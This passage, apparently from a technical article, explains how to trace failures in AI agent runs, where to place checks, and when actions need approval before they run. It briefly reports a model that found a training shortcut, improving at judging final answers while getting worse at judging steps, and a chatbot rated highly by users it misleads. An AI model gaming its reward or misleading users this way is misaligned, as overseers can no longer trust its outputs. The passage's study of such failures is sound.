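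In the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error, which gave another clue to the error's location. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored nearly 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't been trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points. The trained models had evidently learned to find where the reasoning stops, which would be useless for debugging.

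A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced by themselves. The mix determines which method appears best:

| Method | Planted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Classifier on a model's activations | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The activation classifier leads only if planted errors make up more than 63% of the test, and in AFTraj they make up 66%. Part of the difference may come from the kind of task, because every coding failure in the test was planted. For debugging real failures, the natural column is still the better guide, and both language models are far ahead there.

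These results are a reason to discount high scores on planted errors. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, reading the whole log found 68–72% of the errors in a sample of Who&When Pro runs, compared with 15–18% on the original Who&When. DeFA reached 76–80% on the same sample. AgentRx, however, scored within 2 points of whole-log reading with two of the three models and 8 points below it with the third.

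The error's position can also reveal which step is responsible. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always blaming the last step was right for 67–96% of failures in existing benchmarks. Choosing the last step doesn't repair runs, however. When Canale and Soulis made a strong model intervene there, its repair score fell by 17 points.

Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough for a model to recover from a failure. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the annotators' diagnosis of each failure, and on average the models recovered in only about 32% of the runs.

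### A procedure for a failed run

1. Save the log, the environment, the model version and any random seeds before anything changes.
2. Run the whole task again about ten times. If most of the runs succeed, the failure may have been bad luck, and comparing successful and failed runs will probably reveal more than studying one log.
3. Check the log with code for violations that a program can recognise, such as wrong dates, ignored errors and deleted files.
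4. Trace the wrong result backwards to the steps that supplied it. Ask two different language models to name up to three suspects each and quote the evidence, then check the quotations and consider the steps just before each suspect.
5. Restore the state before the most likely suspect and replay it unchanged. If the replay doesn't match the original run, fix the restoration first.
6. Replay the suspect about 12 times with the original action and 12 times with a single corrected action. Raise the number if a smaller effect would matter.
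7. If no single correction helps, try correcting two suspects together.
8. Try the repair on other tasks before adopting it, and record whether replay confirmed the diagnosis or it rests on the log alone.

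## Where to place checks, and which must come before the action

Replaying a run to trace a failure can take millions of tokens, and it won't restore a deleted file. Checks during the run can reduce how much tracing is needed and prevent some of the damage. But each check takes time or money, so a developer needs to know how many steps can go unchecked and which actions must wait for approval.

### How far back outcomes can reveal a bad step

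Suppose an agent is either on track or off track after each step. At every step it has a 2.6% chance of switching, by making a mistake or recovering from one. The run succeeds if the agent ends on track. A mistake just before the end almost always ruins the run. A mistake 100 steps earlier barely changes the result, because the agent switches 2.6 more times on average before the end.

The table compares runs in which a given step went right with runs in which it went wrong. The number of runs is how many an analyst needs in each group to detect the difference, calculated with the formula used earlier for replays.

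| Steps left in the run | Difference in success rate if 2.6% switch per step | Runs needed per side | Difference if 8.2% switch per step | Runs needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 points | 7 | 17 points | 135 |
| 50 | 7 points | 760 | 0.01 points | 220 million |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 150,000 | 0.000002 points | 12 quadrillion |

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a general version of this. Take the situations a run might be in after a good step and after a bad one, and measure how different the two sets of probabilities are. Emadi uses the chi-squared divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. Call its value right after the step Δ². Each later step multiplies it by a factor of at most η (eta), a number below 1. In the example, a switching rate of 2.6% gives η = 0.9 and 8.2% gives 0.7. With k steps left, telling a good step from a bad one takes at least this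 many outcomes:

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

Here ε is the tolerated chance of a false alarm plus the tolerated chance of a miss. Solving for k gives the critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which n outcomes could reveal a bad step. Leaving out a small correction for ε:

critical horizon = ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and about two in the second.

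These values of η are illustrations. Emadi tested the fading only on artificial chains built to have a known factor. In one chain, with 1,000 outcomes and η = 0.7, a simple test identified the step 89% of the time when it was next to the end, but did no better than chance when it was about 23 or more steps back. The formula puts this limit at 26 steps.

To estimate η for a real agent, a developer can restart it from different situations and see how much the results overlap. Emadi gives an invented example with three situations. From "on track", the next step leads to "on track", "minor error" or "fatal error" with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. From "fatal error", the probabilities are 10%, 20% and 70%. These two distributions share 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 percentage points, the smallest overlap of any pair, so η is at most 0.6. Emadi uses a cruder bound of 0.7, which gives a horizon of 32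 steps, while 0.6 gives about 22.

A mistake is harder to detect when the agent might later recover from it or might have failed anyway. Additional steps after the mistake don't by themselves make it harder to detect. If library version B stays installed and lowers the success rate from 90% to 30%, that gap is just as easy to detect after 200 further steps as after 10.

A step beyond the horizon therefore hardly affects the outcome. At the edge of the 110-step horizon, a bad step changes the success rate by at most 0.07 percentage points. A developer who cares only about the current agent's success rate could ignore such a step. But it may have done harm that doesn't show up in the outcome, and it may start to affect the outcome once the agent makes fewer mistakes later in the run.

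### Why repeating the same task helps little

Running each task many times can extend the horizon only so far, because some tasks are easy and others hard, so runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The formula given earlier for correlated steps also applies to these runs. If ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, they provide at most as much information as 1/ρ independent runs, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 runs are equivalent to five independent ones. When Emadi had a language model solve grade-school maths problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 attempts at a problem were equivalent to 2.2 independent attempts.

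Five times as much independent data adds only about 15 steps to the horizon at η = 0.9 and fewer than five at η = 0.7.

The cap applies only to conclusions about tasks in general. Replaying one saved situation 500 times, with fresh randomness each time, gives 500 independent samples of what happens in that situation. However, the difference to be detected still shrinks with every later step.

### How to space the checks

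A check partway through a run evaluates the state the run has reached, for example by testing whether the code still works. The analyst can then assess an earlier step using the result of the next check instead of waiting for the final outcome.

If evidence fades at the same rate throughout, the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest unchecked stretch. Even spacing is best for the worst case, because moving any check shortens one stretch and lengthens another. With H steps and m evenly spaced checks, the longest stretch is H / (m + 1), rounded up. A 300-step run needs at least two checks if the horizon is 110 steps, and at least nine if it is 32. In one of Emadi's simulations, with 20 steps and three checks, the worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing and between 0.69 and 0.77 with the other three arrangements.

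A check can save more than it costs. Emadi describes a 50-stage semiconductor process with η = 0.85, where the final test costs $10 per wafer and an intermediate check costs $50. With Δ² = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 13,700 wafers if there is only a final test, at a cost of $137,000. Adding one check after stage 25 reduces the minimum to about 235 wafers. Testing each wafer now costs $60, so the total is about $14,000.

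When the fading is uneven, check placement depends on the sum of ln(1/η) over a stretch. Emadi's rule is to place each check as late as the available data allow, which uses the fewest checks. In an example with 1,000 customers and 50 contacts between the company and each customer, η is 0.6 for the first 11 contacts and 0.95 after that. The rule places a single check after contact 16.

That leaves almost no margin, because judging the first contact would take at least 960 of the 1,000 customers. A check after contact 7 splits the fading nearly in half and lowers the minimum to about 150. Once developers have decided how many checks to use, they should therefore divide the fading evenly between the stretches instead of making each stretch as long as possible.

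Unreliable checks also lose evidence. A pass-or-fail check that is wrong 15% of the time in both directions loses about as much as seven further steps at η = 0.9, and one that is wrong 30% of the time loses about as much as 17. The best language-model judges that Rahman and colleagues tested on computer-use runs were wrong about 30% of the time, so placing one every ten steps would achieve less than the spacing suggests.

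### When outcomes are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Emadi's. It compares learning a policy from old records that contain a reward for every step (process supervision) with learning from records that contain only the total reward for each run (outcome supervision). Jia and colleagues prove that if the records cover the relevant situations and actions, outcome supervision needs more data by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the run.

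Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then hands them to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. Suppose runs can begin with opening A or B, always pass through the same situation in the middle, and finish with ending C or D:

| | Ending C | Ending D |
|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 5 | 6 |
| Opening B | 3 | 4 |

A is worth 2 more than B whichever ending follows, although nobody scored the openings separately.

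For n recorded runs of H steps, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most a constant times:

H^1.5 × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n)

M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a situation and how often the records contain that action in that situation. If C stays the same, doubling the length of each run requires up to eight times as many runs.

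C can be far smaller than the weights in importance sampling. In the earlier example, the old policy chose each of two actions half the time, and the new one always takes the first. A run of 20 first actions is about a million times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, but each action in it is only twice as likely, so C is 2.

### What divides the two results

Emadi argues that the proof by Jia and colleagues doesn't apply to long chains of fallible steps because coverage worsens exponentially as the chain gets longer. The argument holds for a language-model agent that takes its whole transcript into account. Two of its runs almost never reach the same situation, so the records would have to cover entire runs. Jia and colleagues make the same point about models that generate text token by token.

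Coverage can't be the obstacle in Emadi's artificial chains, though, because the same ten situations recur in every run. Emadi's bound applies to an analyst who looks only at outcomes. An analyst who also records the intermediate situations can estimate how often each leads to the next and work backwards from the end, much as temporal-difference learning does.

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, even with good coverage, the amount of data needed depends on how the steps combine into an outcome. If the outcome is a sum over the steps, learning from only the total multiplies the data needed by about the run length. If every step has to succeed, the number of runs needed can double with each additional step.

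A combination lock with 20 two-way choices shows why. If the records come from random attempts, each correct choice appears in half of them, so coverage is good (C = 2). But only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and the failures all look the same. By Ren and Xie's bound, a learner needs at least about 260,000 attempts to guarantee an average success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible. A check on each choice would reveal the combination after a few attempts.

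This is a worst case, in which the records almost never contain a success. If half the recorded attempts opened the lock, the wrong choices would be easy to identify, because every attempt containing one would fail. Outcomes can therefore replace step checks when runs keep returning to the same situations and changing one step visibly changes the result. A long agent task that ends in a pass or fail often meets neither condition, particularly while the agent still fails most of the time.

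Even short runs can be hard to learn from using outcomes alone. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study systems that explore for themselves instead of learning from records. Outcomes are again enough under a similar coverage condition. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities that determine the reward. With rewards for each step, the number of runs needed grows roughly with the square of that number.

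### Training with step and outcome rewards

Developers often turn outcomes into step rewards by restarting an agent from each step and recording how often it then succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of each action, measured against any fixed policy, is a valid step reward, while using the action value instead can lead to a worse policy.

Suppose a policy first chooses X or Y with equal probability. After X, it succeeds 80% of the time whatever it does next. After Y, one action always succeeds and the other always fails, and the policy picks the right one 30% of the time.

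| Choices | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then either action | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 80% |
| Y, then the right action | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 | −0.25 + 0.7 = 0.45 | 100% |

Training on action values would favour X, because these values count the same chance of success at both steps. The advantages add up to the improvement over the policy's average success rate of 55%, as the performance difference lemma requires.

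Outcome labels can also train a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, and labels every step, then the final result, as right or wrong. The reward is 1 if the label for the final result is accurate and 0 otherwise, so people don't have to label the steps.

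A model with four billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions after training on 3,200 labelled solutions. A model with 72 billion parameters, trained on step labels generated automatically by other methods, scored 78.3. Training raised the step score of a model similar to the smaller one by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by 0.7 points when it gave only the labels.

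The method transfers less well to agents. On a benchmark of agent runs, it raised the rate at which the same four-billion-parameter model found the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a looser link between steps and results, since an agent can fail by leaving something out even if none of its actions was wrong. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept getting better at judging final answers while getting worse at judging steps, so it had evidently found a shortcut. Developers without step labels can't see this decline, so Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training once accuracy on final answers levels off and the model's responses get shorter, which helped limit the decline in their experiments.

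Better step checking also did little to improve the choice of answers. The checker picked a correct solution from eight candidates 73.3% of the time after training, compared with 72.8% before. Knowing where a solution went wrong is more useful for repairing it than for choosing between finished answers.

Step scores can't replace the outcome either. Emadi scored the steps of 50 maths solutions with an automatic test of their arithmetic. Eight solutions gave a wrong answer even though at least 80% of their steps passed, and in six of them every step passed. The test could not detect a misread problem. Training on the average step score would have rewarded all eight.

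Training only on whether every step is right has the opposite problem. If a model gets 95% of its steps right, the training signal over 100 steps is less than 1% as strong as the one from average step accuracy. Emadi therefore suggests starting with average accuracy and giving the all-correct score more weight as the model improves, but reports no test of this schedule.

### Decisions that can wait for review

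All these methods rely on learning from mistakes after they happen. That is acceptable in what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where any small number of decisions matters little. Developers can let the system act, review its decisions, retrain it and accept the mistakes it makes in the meantime. They don't have to anticipate every new situation, because the system can learn from a few minor errors in each one.

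The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ now stand for the most that one bad decision can cost if every later decision is good. This is essentially the number u in DAgger's guarantee. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want, within a constant times:

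ρ × k × √T

Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $10, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit is $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit per decision falls to 10 cents. Learning theory proves limits of this kind for simple models, but they are only a reasonable expectation for neural networks.

Delay matters as much as the size of a mistake. The lender that waits 24 months for results makes 24,000 loans in that time, so k is large even though each loan is small. It can keep the stakes low by lending less under a new model until the first results arrive.

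An action with an irreversible, serious effect falls outside this setting and needs a check before it runs. If one command can destroy data worth $1 million, the formula allows a loss of $100 billion over the same million decisions, which is not a useful guarantee. Retraining may prevent the next deletion, but it doesn't recover the data.

Developers can often make an action reversible instead of checking it beforehand. An agent can move files to a holding folder rather than delete them, work on a copy of the database, or hold emails in a queue for ten minutes. Suppose 1 deletion in 10,000 would destroy something worth $100,000. The expected loss is $10 per deletion, so it is worth paying a person $2 to approve each one. If a backup reduces the damage to $50, the expected loss falls to half a cent per deletion, and an automatic check afterwards is enough.

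Low-stakes decisions still need good judgement, because thousands of them can add up to serious harm if reviewers can't tell which ones are bad. For example, users may give high ratings to a chatbot that misleads them.

### States with no way back

It is easy to write a rule that stops an agent before a delete command, but in intensive care, a series of ordinary-looking doses can leave a patient in a condition that no treatment can reverse. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) calls this a dead end. The definition is stricter than that of a point of no return because it requires that even the best possible treatment would fail, whereas a point of no return depends on how well a particular agent would carry on.

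They learn two value functions from patient records. The first gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and assumes the best available treatment from then on. Its value for each treatment is therefore an estimate of the lowest achievable risk of death, multiplied by −1. The second gives +1 for recovery and estimates the highest achievable chance of it. In a dead end, the first value is −1 and the second is 0, so each estimate can confirm the other.

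The first value also limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

probability of choosing a treatment ≤ 1 + its value under the first function

If a treatment leaves a 90% risk of death even with the best later care, its value is −0.9 and the policy may choose it at most 10% of the time. Death is certain from a dead end, so the risk of death is at least as high as the risk of reaching one, and the limit covers both. If every treatment has a value close to −1, the rule doesn't help choose between them, and a warning would have had to come earlier to be useful.

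This aim is more modest than the AI Clinician's, because the method identifies treatments to avoid without having to find the best one. In records of sepsis patients, it found apparent dead ends and differences between the treatments it classified as safe and those doctors gave.

The records can't prove that a condition was hopeless. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die, those patients die, and their condition looks like a dead end even if some untried treatment would have saved them. The estimates are therefore better for prompting doctors to reconsider a treatment than for deciding when to give up on a patient.

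A treatment can also have an acceptable average result and still carry a serious risk. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) estimates the whole range of possible results for each treatment and judges the treatment by the worst part of that range. On intensive-care records, this method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original method and increased detection by 20%. A more cautious setting gives earlier warnings but flags more patients who would have recovered.

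### Matching the check to the decision

The right check depends on when a trustworthy verdict arrives and on whether anyone can undo the action by then.

| When the verdict arrives | Can the action be undone? | Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Yes | Automatic check after each step, then undo and retry | Code that doesn't compile |
| At the end of the run, within the critical horizon | Yes | Outcome checks on many runs, then retraining | Choice of library version |
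| At the end of the run, beyond the critical horizon | Yes | Checks on the situation during the run, evenly spaced if evidence fades evenly | An early assumption in a task of several hundred steps |
| After months or years | Mostly: each loss is small | A limit on the number of decisions, early measurements and random audits | Loans under a new model |
| At once | No | A rule or a person's approval before the action, or a backup that makes it reversible | Deleting the only copy of a file |
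| After weeks or years | No | Expert approval before the action, estimates of dead ends, and a controlled trial before wide use | A new treatment policy in intensive care |
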